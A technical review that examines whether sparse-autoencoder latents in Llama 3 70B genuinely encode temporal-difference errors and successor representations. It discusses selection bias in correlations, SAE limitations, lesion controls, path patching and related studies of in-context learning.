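Searching thousands of latents for the best match will turn up some correlation even if none of them is related to TD errors. Over n independent samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest absolute value among M such correlations is at most roughly √(2 ln 2M)/√n. The table gives this limit for the values of n and M in the two reward tasks.

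| Independent samples | Best of 16,384 latents | Best of 30 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (one run of the fruit game) | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 320 (one run of the grid task) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 18,000 (all vectors from the fruit game) | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Selection could account for a correlation of 0.58 only if the researchers searched all 16,384 latents separately in each run. The right-hand column is more realistic, because only a few dozen latents were active and a latent that never varies can't correlate with anything. Searching 80 layers raises the limit. With 30 active latents in each layer, the best of the 2,400 could reach about 0.53 in a single run of the fruit game, but only 0.03 over all the vectors.

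It therefore matters whether the researchers computed each correlation over all runs together or run by run. In the task without rewards, they took the highest correlation in each run and averaged the results, but they do not specify the procedure for the two reward tasks. The code would show which they used, but Demircan's publication list links to code for some other papers and not for this one. The plots are somewhat reassuring because they show the same layer 34 latent in every plotted run, and a latent that matched by luck in one run would be unlikely to match in the others. The objection does not apply to the grid correlations of 0.75 and above under either procedure.

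Slow drift is a more serious problem than selection. The limits in the table assume independent samples, but successive values of an averaged TD error are very similar, and a latent may also change slowly. If a and b are the correlations of each series with itself one step earlier, then n samples are equivalent to about n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab) independent ones. With a = b = 0.9, the 60 moves of a run are equivalent to about 6 independent samples, so few that two unrelated series can easily show a high correlation.

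More runs help only if they drift in different directions, and these are likely to drift the same way. In every run, the learner's errors start large and shrink as it learns, while the prompt gets steadily longer. Any latent that responds to prompt length will therefore share this trend with δ in all 300 runs.

*Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations in language models are strongly non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties shift over the course of a text, and that they occupy more dimensions as the text goes on. Standard SAEs assume instead that concepts are independent over time. The paper proposes an SAE that splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new. This split would be useful for finding TD errors, because a slow trend should end up in the predictable part and a reaction to an unexpected reward in the new part.

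The random-reward agent in the grid task partly controls for drift, because its values also wander over time. But its rewards average zero, whereas the real agent loses a point on almost every step, so the real agent's value estimates tend to fall from 0 as it learns. A latent with a steady trend could match these values better than the random-reward agent's simply because both have a trend. A stricter check would compare the latent's activity in one run with δ from the same point of another run. If the match were as close as it is within a single run, it would have to come from a trend that the runs share, because their choices and rewards differ.

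### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Some objections apply to SAEs in general. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on Stanford University's website, points out that an SAE's copy of its input always loses information, because training forces most latents to be inactive. If Llama carries a TD error in the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, the search will miss it. The critique also notes that the latents are not unique, since a different set of features can produce even a perfect copy with the same number of active latents. Demircan and colleagues describe a single SAE for each layer and task, and a second one trained from different random starting weights might have a better TD latent than the one in layer 34, or none at all.

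Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard penalty on activity also makes the remaining latents systematically too weak. Reducing them all by the same proportion would not change correlations, but the penalty can also push weak activity to zero, which might erase small TD errors. Newer designs avoid the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest latents instead.

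According to *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026), SAEs often find only noisy features or features tied to particular words and short stretches of text. Demircan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by recording at a single word. The words just before it still differ, though, so a latent that responds to "apple" will correlate with value if the apple is the better fruit.

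There is also evidence that SAEs can find abstract information that a model extracts from its prompt. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* describes latents that encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding these latents to the activations makes the model perform the task without any examples. A TD latent would be harder to find, because it has to track a quantity that changes with every move, while the task in such a prompt stays the same.

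Two further comparisons would show how much the SAEs contribute. One is a linear probe that predicts δ directly from the 8,192 numbers in the residual stream. The researcher would have to test it on held-out runs, because a probe with that many weights can fit 18,000 samples of pure noise with a correlation of about 0.67. An SAE latent has the advantage that it can't overfit in this way. But if the probe's correlation on held-out runs were much higher than 0.58, the SAE would be missing most of the signal.

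The other comparison uses a transformer with random weights that processes the same prompts. This transformer has learned nothing, so any of its latents that match δ must reflect patterns in the prompts themselves. Demircan and colleagues report neither comparison for the reward tasks.

### Uncertainty and future options in an exploration game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) applies a similar method to *Little Alchemy 2*, a game with many more choices. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements to make new ones. Of 259,560 possible combinations, 3,452 work. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B found 25, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177.

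Pan and colleagues looked for two quantities inside Llama 3.1 70B. The first was uncertainty, which depends on how often the player has already used an element:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

Here T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has chosen the element. The second was *empowerment*, which is how useful a combination is expected to be for making further elements. It is the probability that the combination works times the average empowerment of what it might produce. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Empowerment resembles an action value because it depends on what a choice makes possible later.

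The best latent for uncertainty was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the best for empowerment was in layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. Both correlations have simpler explanations. After 100 attempts, U is 2.15 for an unused element, 1.07 for one used three times and 0.54 for one used 15 times (with natural logarithms). U therefore reflects how often an element has been used, and a latent that tracks how often a word has appeared in the prompt would match it. Empowerment depends largely on the meaning of the words, which Llama could have learned in training rather than from the game.

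Pan and colleagues also found that latents in layer 1 predicted the model's choices best. They infer that the model may choose before it has processed empowerment, which they describe as thinking too fast. But a signal in an early layer can predict a choice that the model makes in a later one. For example, if Llama tends to pick elements it has rarely used, a word count in layer 1 will predict its choices even if later layers alone determine them.

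Llama 3.1's choices depended very little on empowerment, even though one of its latents tracked it. Setting this latent to zero reduced the dependence further. Setting the uncertainty latent to zero had a far larger effect, making most of the model's moves invalid. Zeroing a latent that represented only uncertainty should have changed only which elements the model preferred, so this one probably also carried information the model needed to follow the game at all.

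## What happens when the matching features are switched off

The latent in layer 34 rises and falls with the TD error, but Llama may not use it. A network can hold accurate information in places where changing it has no effect on the output, or the wrong effect. *COMPASS* (2026) gives an example from mathematics problems. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and the researchers found the heads whose activity best distinguished correct from incorrect solutions. Pushing those heads towards the "correct" pattern lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of problems from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8 to 30.6 per cent. When the researchers instead chose heads by their effect on the next token, accuracy improved consistently.

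### What a causal claim requires

A signal is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if adding it produces the behaviour when nothing in the prompt would. Its effect is *specific* if other abilities stay intact and similar changes elsewhere in the network do not have the same effect.

Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it, but a small effect is hard to interpret because the network may have other copies of the signal. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines how a language model chooses between options that involve pain or pleasure. Removing the part of the activations that separates pain from pleasure only slightly weakened the model's preference, although large changes to the activations along such directions did shift the decision. The paper attributes the small effect of removal to many attention heads sharing the computation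 and partly duplicating one another.

A strong result can also mislead. When Pan and colleagues set their uncertainty latent to zero, most of the model's moves became invalid. The same standards apply to Xu and colleagues' value neurons, which predict a model's own chance of success.

### Lesions in the fruit game and on the grid

In the fruit game, Demircan and colleagues set the TD latent to zero and replaced Llama's layer 34 activations with the SAE's reconstruction just before each choice. They also tried multiplying the latent by −10. On the grid, where Llama predicts an agent's moves, they zeroed four latents in four different layers to get a stronger effect. As a control, they zeroed the latent in the same layer that had the lowest correlation with δ.

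| Task and intervention | Effect of changing the TD latents | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit game, one latent set to 0 | Llama earned significantly fewer points | Not reported |
| Fruit game, one latent set to 0 | Q-learning predicted Llama's choices less well | No such decline |
| Fruit game, one latent multiplied by −10 | Later layers matched Q-values and δ much less closely | Not reported |
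| Grid, four latents set to 0 | Llama predicted the agent's moves significantly less well | Very small change |
| Grid, four latents set to 0 or scaled | Later layers matched Q-values and δ less closely | Not reported |

The drop in prediction on the grid is the most convincing of these results. It has a control, and Llama is given the same record of moves with and without the lesion. In the fruit game, a poor choice also changes Llama's later input, so some of the lost points may come from less useful experience. But the grid result does not establish that the latents carry TD errors, because zeroing latents that encoded distance to the goal would also make Llama worse at predicting the agent's moves.

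The poorer fit to Q-learning in the fruit game is weaker evidence, because any lesion that makes choices more random has this effect. If a learning model gives its preferred action a probability of 0.8, its average negative log-likelihood is 0.50 per move for a player who follows those probabilities and 0.92 for a player who flips a coin. A comparison with the myopic model would be more informative. If the latent helps Llama take later rewards into account, the lesion should reduce Q-learning's lead over the myopic model. Demircan and colleagues report only the Q-learning fit after the lesion.

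### What the control lesion rules out

Swapping in the SAE's copy changes the activations even before anyone touches a latent. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, a study of a small Microsoft model named Phi-3 Mini, notes that this reconstruction error affects the model's performance. If h is the original vector, ĥ is the copy, z is the latent's activity and d is the direction in which the latent pushes the copy, the lesion changes the activations by

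(ĥ − h) − zd

Only the second term comes from the TD latent. A researcher could isolate it by comparing the lesion with a run that uses the complete copy ĥ, or by subtracting zd directly from the original vector. Demircan and colleagues describe neither check.

The control lesion may have unintentionally tested only the SAE's reconstruction error, ĥ − h. At most about 30 of the 16,384 latents in a layer were active. If the control latent was one of the inactive ones, its activation z was always 0, and the lesion changed the layer's activations by exactly ĥ − h. The result on the grid would then show that this error does little harm there, but not that the TD latents matter more than other active latents.

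The paper describes the control latent as the one with the "lowest correlation" with δ, which could mean the correlation closest to zero or the most negative one. If it means closest to zero, the control could have been inactive, because some programs record a correlation of zero for a latent that never varies. In their task without rewards, Demircan and colleagues considered only latents that varied, and if they did the same in the reward tasks, the control was active. If it means most negative, the control would itself carry information about δ, with the sign reversed.

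With so few active latents, a researcher could lesion each one in turn. If there were 30 and they were otherwise alike, the TD latent would have the largest effect by chance only one time in 30. The fairest comparison would be with latents that change the activations by similar amounts.

Studies of attention heads already use controls of this kind. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines how language models track which object is in which box. The researchers compared their identified set of heads to ten random sets of the same size. They also used *mean ablation*, which replaces an activation with its average rather than zero.

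A control matters most for the effects in later layers. Multiplying a latent by −10 changes the activations 11 times as much as setting it to zero, and gives the latent a negative value it never has in normal use. The later SAEs were trained on ordinary activations, and *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* points out that an SAE may fail on vectors unlike those it was trained on. The weaker correlations could therefore mean that Llama no longer computes values properly, or that the later SAEs no longer describe its activations well. A control that multiplies an unrelated active latent by −10, and changes the activations by the same amount, would help distinguish these possibilities.

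### Zero activity and zero error

Setting a TD latent to zero may not set the TD error to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the latent's activity is 5 + δ, where δ is the TD error, so that it rests at 5 when an outcome is as expected. Setting the latent to zero would then have the same effect as a TD error of −5. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, each visit would lower the learner's estimate by half a point regardless of the outcome, and the learner would gradually become less likely to repeat whatever it had just done. To remove the signal, a researcher would have to hold the latent at its resting level.

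If the latent represents only positive errors, setting it to zero removes those but leaves negative errors, assuming that another latent represents them. Multiplying it by −10 turns each positive error into a negative one ten times as large. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 values going right at the apple at 5 and then gets 9 points. Its error is 4, but the altered signal is −40, so the estimate drops to 1. Next time the error is 8 and the estimate drops to −7. The learner abandons better options faster, so Llama should score below chance. General damage would more likely bring its score down to about chance. Demircan and colleagues ran the fruit game with the latent scaled, but they report points only for the latent set to zero.

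### Predictions that separate a TD error from general damage

Under the update rule Q ← Q + αδ, the estimate Q doesn't change when the error δ is 0. Silencing the error should therefore make play worse by stopping further learning, without erasing what the model has already learned.

After 15 nine-point episodes, the earlier learner values going right at the apple at 7.15. Suppose it values going left there at 3. If a researcher silences δ and the game stays the same, the learner should still prefer going right. General damage would weaken that preference immediately.

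If going right stops earning points, an ordinary learner's estimate shrinks by a tenth on each visit, to 4.69 after four visits and 2.77 after nine, and the learner then prefers going left. Silencing δ does no harm before this change, but afterward the estimate stays at 7.15 and the learner keeps going right indefinitely.

Adding an error tests sufficiency. Suppose the learner goes left at the start and a researcher adds 5 to δ when it reaches the apple. Its estimate for going left rises by an extra 0.5. If left and right would otherwise have had equal values, a softmax that weights each action by the exponential of its value now gives left a probability of 0.62. The change should appear at the start of the next episode, and the choice at the apple should stay the same because the added error does not apply to it. Adding the same error after the learner goes right should make right more attractive,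 which would not happen if the latent only pushed Llama towards the word "left".

| Intervention | If the latent carries δ | If the lesion causes general damage | Result reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the latent to 0 throughout | Worse choices | Worse choices | Yes |
| Silence δ after learning | Preferences stay the same | Preferences weaken immediately | No |
| Silence δ, then change the rewards | Old preferences persist | Choices are erratic before and after the change | No |
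| Add a positive δ after an action | That action becomes more likely in the next episode | No consistent preference for that action | No |
| Reverse the sign of δ | Performance falls below chance | Performance falls to about chance | No |

Demircan and colleagues had versions of the fruit game in which the rewards or destinations changed halfway through, but they report no lesions in those runs. Because they lesioned the latent before every choice, their results don't show whether the lesions impaired Llama's learning or its use of what it had learned.

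These tests need care because a transformer has no table of stored values. What Llama has learned by episode 15 must either be present in the activations at earlier positions in the prompt or be recomputed from the text. If it is present in the activations, lesioning the latent only at positions after episode 15 should leave the learned preferences intact. If it is recomputed, Llama might use the latent to rebuild all its estimates at every choice, and lesioning the latent at the current position alone could erase old preferences too. Adding a positive error is the more useful test here, because general damage would not be expected to favour the action Llama has just taken.

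### How a circuit could compute the error

Lesions can show that a latent matters, but not how the network produces it. A *circuit* account would identify the heads and other components that compute the TD error and trace the connections between them. The formula for δ suggests that some heads would have to fetch the reward, and others the value of the next state and the old estimate. Because layers add their results to the residual stream, a component could subtract the old estimate by writing it with a negative sign. The MLP, which works on each position separately, could also compute the difference.

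*Path patching* tests whether information travels along a proposed connection. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method for pairs of heads. In the fruit game, a researcher could start with two prompts that differ only in the points for the last episode, say 9 and 2, and proceed as follows:

1. Run the prompt with 2 points and save the output of the head that seems to fetch the reward.
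2. Run the prompt with 9 points, but insert the saved output at that head. Record how this changes a later head.
3. Run the prompt with 9 points again, changing only the later head to match the recording, and measure the effect on the model's choice.

If the choice changes in the third run, the later head passes on information it received from the first head. The box study used two versions of this method, one for changes in what a head copies and one for changes in where it attends. The distinction would be useful here too, because a head might copy the wrong number of points or attend to the wrong episode.

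The researcher could also measure the activity of the TD latent as the end of the path. Changing the reward from 9 to 2 should lower the signal by the equivalent of 7 points. Raising the old estimate by 2 should lower it by 2, and raising the value of the next state by 2 should raise it by 1.98. A latent that tracked only raw reward would change in the first case but not in the other two. A latent that tracked surprise would change with the size of the error but not with its sign.

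Demircan and colleagues leave open whether *induction heads* produce the TD signals. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. When Llama reads that it sees an apple, such a head could retrieve the choice Llama made when it saw one before. With help from other heads, it might also retrieve the points that followed. But retrieval alone does not explain how the network would subtract the old estimate, which a TD signal requires.

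Lesioning induction heads would not show whether Llama uses TD learning. According to *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), these heads are especially important for recalling items in order. Without them, Llama would probably struggle to use past episodes at all, which would impair planning or copying as much as TD learning. The same study shows why controls are needed, since lesioning induction heads and lesioning random heads both commonly made models favour recent items more strongly.

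### Circuit studies of learning from examples and rewards

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* shows how this kind of work can be done. The researchers adapted an earlier method to Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model with 30 times as many parameters as the network in the earlier work. They found latents that make the model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and others, active earlier in the prompt, that detect when an example has completed a task. They traced causal links from the detecting latents to the executing ones through the attention and MLP sublayers.

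A similar study of TD learning would start with latents that respond to points and to the current state, then trace their influence to the TD latent, from there to latents for action values, and finally to the choice. Each link could be tested with the numerical changes described above. The result might not hold for every model. In the box study, one group of heads was part of the circuit in some models but not in the final circuit for Gemma-9B, so Gemma and Llama might also compute matching TD signals in different ways.

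In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Qwen3-32B wrote several responses to a creative writing task, and each received a score of 1 or 10. The researchers measured how much each attention head in the last 32 layers attended to each response. Many heads attended more to high-scoring responses, and others more to low-scoring ones. Heads like these could fetch past rewards, but a correlation between attention and score does not show what the model does with the information.

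*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) comes closer to a causal account. It identifies heads that specialise in scores and reports that manipulating them changes how strongly the model's probabilities follow the scores. Removing information about the scores had little effect in early layers and the greatest effect in late ones, with a slight recovery at the end. The effect may be small in ordinary use, since Kwon and colleagues found that adding scores only slightly changed how likely a model was to repeat an earlier program.

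The paper compares this mechanism with REINFORCE, a method that raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that followed. REINFORCE can do this without estimating the value of any state, so evidence for it is not evidence for TD learning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) gives another reason for caution, as it concludes that transformers trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning do not use standard model-free methods, the family that includes both TD learning and REINFORCE.

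Ending an episode of the fruit game early could distinguish TD learning from REINFORCE. Suppose the learner values the best choice at the apple at 7.15 and going right at the start at 0. It goes right, unexpectedly reaches the apple, and the episode ends before it earns any points. TD learning produces an error of 7.08 and raises the estimate for going right to 0.71. REINFORCE leaves the preference unchanged because there was no reward. A planner would also start to favour going right, so researchers would still need to trace the computation inside the network to tell planning from TD learning.

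## Temporal-difference learning without reward on a hidden graph

In the two reward tasks, a latent that matches the TD error may instead track recent points or the distance to a goal. Demircan and colleagues also gave Llama 3 70B a task without points or a goal, where it only had to predict the next word in a list. TD learning is still possible in this task because a learner can correct its predictions about future states the same way it corrects predictions about future rewards.

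### Predicting visits instead of rewards

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table M with a row and a column for every state. The entry M(s,s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the learner expects when it starts in s:

M(s,s′) = E[x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …]

Here xₜ is 1 if the learner is in s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. Being in s at the start counts as a visit, so M(s,s) is at least 1.

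Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row. From A or C a walker can only go to B, and from B it goes to A or C with equal probability. With γ = 0.5, the correct table is:

| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

A learner calculates a room's value by multiplying each number in its row by the reward for the corresponding room and adding the results. If each visit to C earns 6 points and the other rooms earn nothing, A is worth 1 point, B is worth 2 and C is worth 7. If the points move to another room, the learner can immediately calculate the new values from the same table. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) describes this flexibility as the main advantage over learning values directly.

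A TD learner corrects a whole row of M after each step from s to s′:

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + αδ

The row vector 1ₛ, which has a 1 for state s and 0 everywhere else, replaces the reward, so the error δ is now a vector with one number per state. The table below shows the updates for a learner with α = 0.1 whose initial estimates count only the current visit.

| Step | Error for A, B, C | Corrected row |
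|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0, 0.5, 0 | A: 1, 0.05, 0 |
| B to C | 0, 0, 0.5 | B: 0, 1, 0.05 |
| C to B | 0, 0.5, 0.025 | C: 0, 0.05, 1.003 |
| B to A | 0.5, 0.025, −0.05 | B: 0.05, 1.003, 0.045 |
| A to B | 0.025, 0.451, 0.023 | A: 1.003, 0.095, 0.002 |

After the last step, row A predicts a few visits to C, although C never follows A directly. The learner got this information from row B.

### A walk through three communities

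Demircan and colleagues used a graph of 15 nodes in three communities of five. Each community has two *bottleneck* nodes that link it to the other communities. Every node has four neighbours. The researchers named the nodes after objects such as "cake" and "horse", then used a random walk to generate a list of 401 names. They repeated this 20 times with new names and recorded Llama's activations at the comma after each name.

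Llama's accuracy in predicting the next name reached its ceiling after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3 per cent. The ceiling is 25 per cent because the walk moves to each of the four neighbours equally often. But Llama could reach it by copying the name that followed the current one on its last appearance, since any valid neighbour is right a quarter of the time.

The activations contain more than copying requires. Two-dimensional maps of the 15 nodes drawn from Llama's activations increasingly resembled a map drawn from M in later layers. A linear classifier could also tell bottlenecks from other nodes from about layer 20 onwards, with the best results about halfway through the network. The researchers tested it on runs it had not trained on, so it could not rely on the names. A classifier that never predicted a bottleneck would be right 60 per cent of the time, because only six of the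 15 nodes are bottlenecks.

To test whether TD learning produced this knowledge, the researchers trained an SAE for each layer and compared its latents with two learners. One learned M from TD errors, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05. The other counted transitions to build a table T, where T(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Its error signal was *surprise*, which is −log T for the node the walk reached and −log(1 − T) for every other node.

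| Quantity | Highest correlation in any layer |
|---|---|
| Successor representation M | 0.62 |
| Transition table T | 0.49 |
| TD error for M | 0.60 |
| Surprise under T | 0.18 |

Each figure is an average over the best latent for each node, and selecting the best latent raises all four figures. A second method, which compares whole sets of activations instead of single latents, also favoured M and its TD error. The results for Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B were similar.

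Part of the large gap between the TD error and surprise seems to be good evidence that Llama's latents respond to structure beyond the next step. When the walk crosses into another community, the TD error is large because the expected future visits change, but surprise is no larger than usual because the crossing is as likely as any other step from that node.

The two error signals also behave differently early in the run. The table M contains almost no predictions at the start, so its TD error does little more than mark a single word in the walk, and a latent that recognises that word would match it. Surprise, by contrast, is infinite for any transition with an estimated probability of zero. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled such cases, and a few enormous early values could make the correlation very low.

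### Why M and T have the same geometry

The probabilities of being in each state after two steps are given by T², after three steps by T³, and so on. Adding up the discounted probabilities gives M, as Millidge shows:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

Here I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. An *eigenvector* of T is a pattern v, with one number per node, that T only rescales, so Tv = λv. It follows that

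Mv = v / (1 − γλ)

M and T therefore have the same eigenvectors and differ only in the weight on each one. The weights for the 15-node graph, calculated here with γ = 0.99, are as follows.

| Pattern | Number of eigenvectors | Weight in T | Weight in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number at every node | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Differences between communities | 2 | 0.89 | 8.57 |
| Finer differences | 12 | −0.55 to 0.16 | 0.65 to 1.19 |

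A map of the nodes mainly shows the patterns with the most weight, apart from the constant one, which doesn't separate any nodes. In both tables, these patterns are the differences between communities, so either table would produce a map with three clusters.

The weights also point to a simple explanation for M's higher correlation. Apart from the constant pattern, differences between communities make up 94 per cent of the variance in M but only 58 per cent in T. A signal that only marked whether the walk was in a node's community would correlate on average at 0.94 with that node's column in M and 0.72 with its column in T. The ratio of these two figures is about 1.3, as is the ratio of Llama's correlations, 0.62 and 0.49. The agreement may be a coincidence, because these calculations use the correct tables, whereas the researchers used tables that their learners were still building. But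 M's higher correlation could come from latents that track the current community, however Llama computes it.

A learner can also calculate M without any TD errors. It counts transitions to get T, starts with M = I, and repeats

M ← I + γTM

Each round replaces each row with one visit to the current state plus the discounted average of its neighbours' rows. In the three-room example, row A goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0), then to (1.13, 0.5, 0.13), and after four rounds reaches (1.16, 0.63, 0.16), close to the correct values. Millidge shows that this is equivalent to personalised PageRank, a version of the method Google first used to rank web pages. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama with T itself, but not with a table computed from T this way.

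### The lesion at layer 64

The latent most strongly correlated with the TD error was in layer 64. Setting it to zero reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. A valid neighbour is right a quarter of the time, so the share of predictions that were valid neighbours fell from about 97 to 76 per cent. In later layers, the latents matched M less closely, and the communities in layer 65 looked distorted. The correlation with the TD error also dropped, but recovered within a few layers.

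The recovery could mean that later layers recompute the TD error from the rest of the prompt. But the lesion appears to have had a more lasting effect on M. Because a TD error for M is a difference between rows of M, damage to Llama's version of M should also damage its TD errors. One possible explanation is that the latents in later layers match the TD error through something simpler, such as the identity of the current word.

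One latent also had a surprisingly broad effect. The TD error in this task has 15 components, one per node, and a single latent can represent only one number at a time. A latent that carried the error for one node should mainly affect predictions about that node. The distortion of the whole map suggests that this latent carried more general information, or that replacing the activations with the SAE's copy caused some of the damage. The researchers report no control lesion for this task.

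### Maps of a grid in a smaller model

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of geometry without assuming TD learning. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, they placed 16 unrelated words on a 4×4 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk on it. After enough steps, the average activations for the words formed a grid in their two main directions of variation. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle stayed in the first two directions and the new order appeared in the next two.

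Park and colleagues measured the match with *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between the activations of words that are neighbours on the graph. This energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy started to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict valid steps. They also proved that if activations minimise this energy without all becoming identical, their main directions are the smoothest patterns on the graph. On a graph where every node has the same number of neighbours, these are the top eigenvectors of T and M.

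Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, unlike that of a program that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. This result does not rule out a copying process that needs more examples to become reliable.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes such a process. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the position of the word after it. Induction heads then use this information to copy the word that followed the current word earlier in the sequence, which in a random walk is always a valid neighbour.

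Arditi tested the proposal by switching off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. With all heads intact, the model assigned about 90 per cent of its probability to valid neighbours.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid visible in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 85% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% | No |

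The second-to-last row is the most informative. In that case the model lost most of its ability to predict but kept the grid, so the grid alone is evidently not enough for good predictions.

Arditi explains the grid as a by-product of the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging over many occurrences of a word mixes its vector with those of its neighbours:

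new vector = own vector + average of the neighbours' vectors

Arditi applied this rule once to 16 random vectors, and a clear grid appeared. The rule multiplies the vectors by I + T, the first two terms of the series for M with γ = 1. One round of mixing can therefore produce a map like M's without learning long-run visits. However, previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, and Arditi acknowledges that this simple model does not explain why the grid appears only after many words.

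Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a fuller account in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They proved that if attention at each layer averages over a word's own earlier positions and those of its neighbours, the smoothest patterns on the graph come to dominate, given a long enough prompt and enough layers. The proof involves no errors or rewards. It assumes the attention patterns instead of deriving them, though the types of attention it allows cover more than 70 per cent of the connections they measured in real models.

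### Whether the model uses the map

The geometry could affect predictions even if it is a by-product. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tests this by removing the three directions that contained most of the grid. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced the probability to 28 per cent, and doing both reduced it to 20 per cent, close to the chance level of 18.8. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the model makes its predictions. But these directions also help to distinguish the words from each other, so removing them could impair copying as well. Random directions contain little of that information, so they are not a strict control.

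In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt. When both graphs used the same words in equal proportions, Llama 3.1 8B represented them in separate directions at the same time. They argue that a copying circuit would have blended the two graphs into one. But mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs could also leave two separate patterns if the graphs arrange the words very differently. The activations also fit the ring slightly worse with a longer prompt, going from 0.785 to 0.828 on a measure where lower is better.

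Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interventions are more convincing. When they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations on a ring prompt, its preference shifted 45 per cent as much as it would with a real grid prompt. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate together.

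A successor representation is useful mainly because a learner can apply it to new goals. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested a similar ability in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. After a walk on a grid, the prompt gave word pairs that followed a rule such as "two steps down" and asked for the partner of a new word. The models' accuracy was about 40 per cent on the 4×4 grid and often lower on other graphs. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75 per cent. They could learn the rule but made poor use of the map in their own activations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion with an adapted version of this task. None of these models is as large as Llama 3 70B, which may use its map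 better.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Changing one part of the graph would help distinguish the explanations. Suppose a learner knows the correct table for the three rooms, and the prompt then repeats the pair "B, C" until three quarters of all moves from B have gone to C. A learner that counts transitions and recalculates M immediately raises the expected visits to C starting from A from 0.17 to 0.25. A TD learner that updates after each step changes only row B at first, and row A stays the same until the walk next goes from A to B.

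| Test | TD update after each step | Counting, then averaging | Copying with one round of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word accuracy | Reaches the ceiling | Reaches the ceiling | Reaches the ceiling |
| Map of the nodes | Resembles the graph | Resembles the graph | Resembles the graph |
| Extra "B, C" pairs | Row A changes later | Row A changes at once | A's vector stays the same |
| Silencing δ | Learning stops, but old predictions remain | No effect | No effect |

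The published results for the 15-node graph cover the first two rows, where the explanations agree, and a lesion that resembles the fourth row. The lesion experiment silenced the latent but did not test whether predictions from earlier in the walk survived.

A transformer might also apply TD updates to the entire prompt at once, which would make the third test less useful. Averaged over all moves from a state s, the TD error is 1ₛ + γ(TM)(s,·) − M(s,·). With a learning rate of 1, the old row cancels out and the update becomes M ← I + γTM, the same as averaging over neighbours. With a smaller learning rate, each update moves only part of the way to that average. To distinguish TD updates from neighbour averaging, researchers would have to find out whether the network subtracts its old estimate from the new one or replaces it.

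## How attention layers can carry out temporal-difference updates

TD learning requires a network to subtract its old estimate of a state's value from a newer one. Wang and colleagues proved that attention layers can do this by working out weights by hand for a simplified transformer, with which each layer performs one TD update on the experience in the prompt. Their network evaluates a fixed policy, so it outputs the value of a state and does not choose actions.

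### The prompt and the weights

The prompt is a table of numbers instead of text. Each column describes one transition, from a state s to a state s′ with reward R, and has three parts:

- **φ**, a list of d numbers (the *features*) that describes s
- **γφ′**, the features of s′ multiplied by the discount
- **R**, the reward

The last column is the query. It contains the features of the state to evaluate, followed by zeros.

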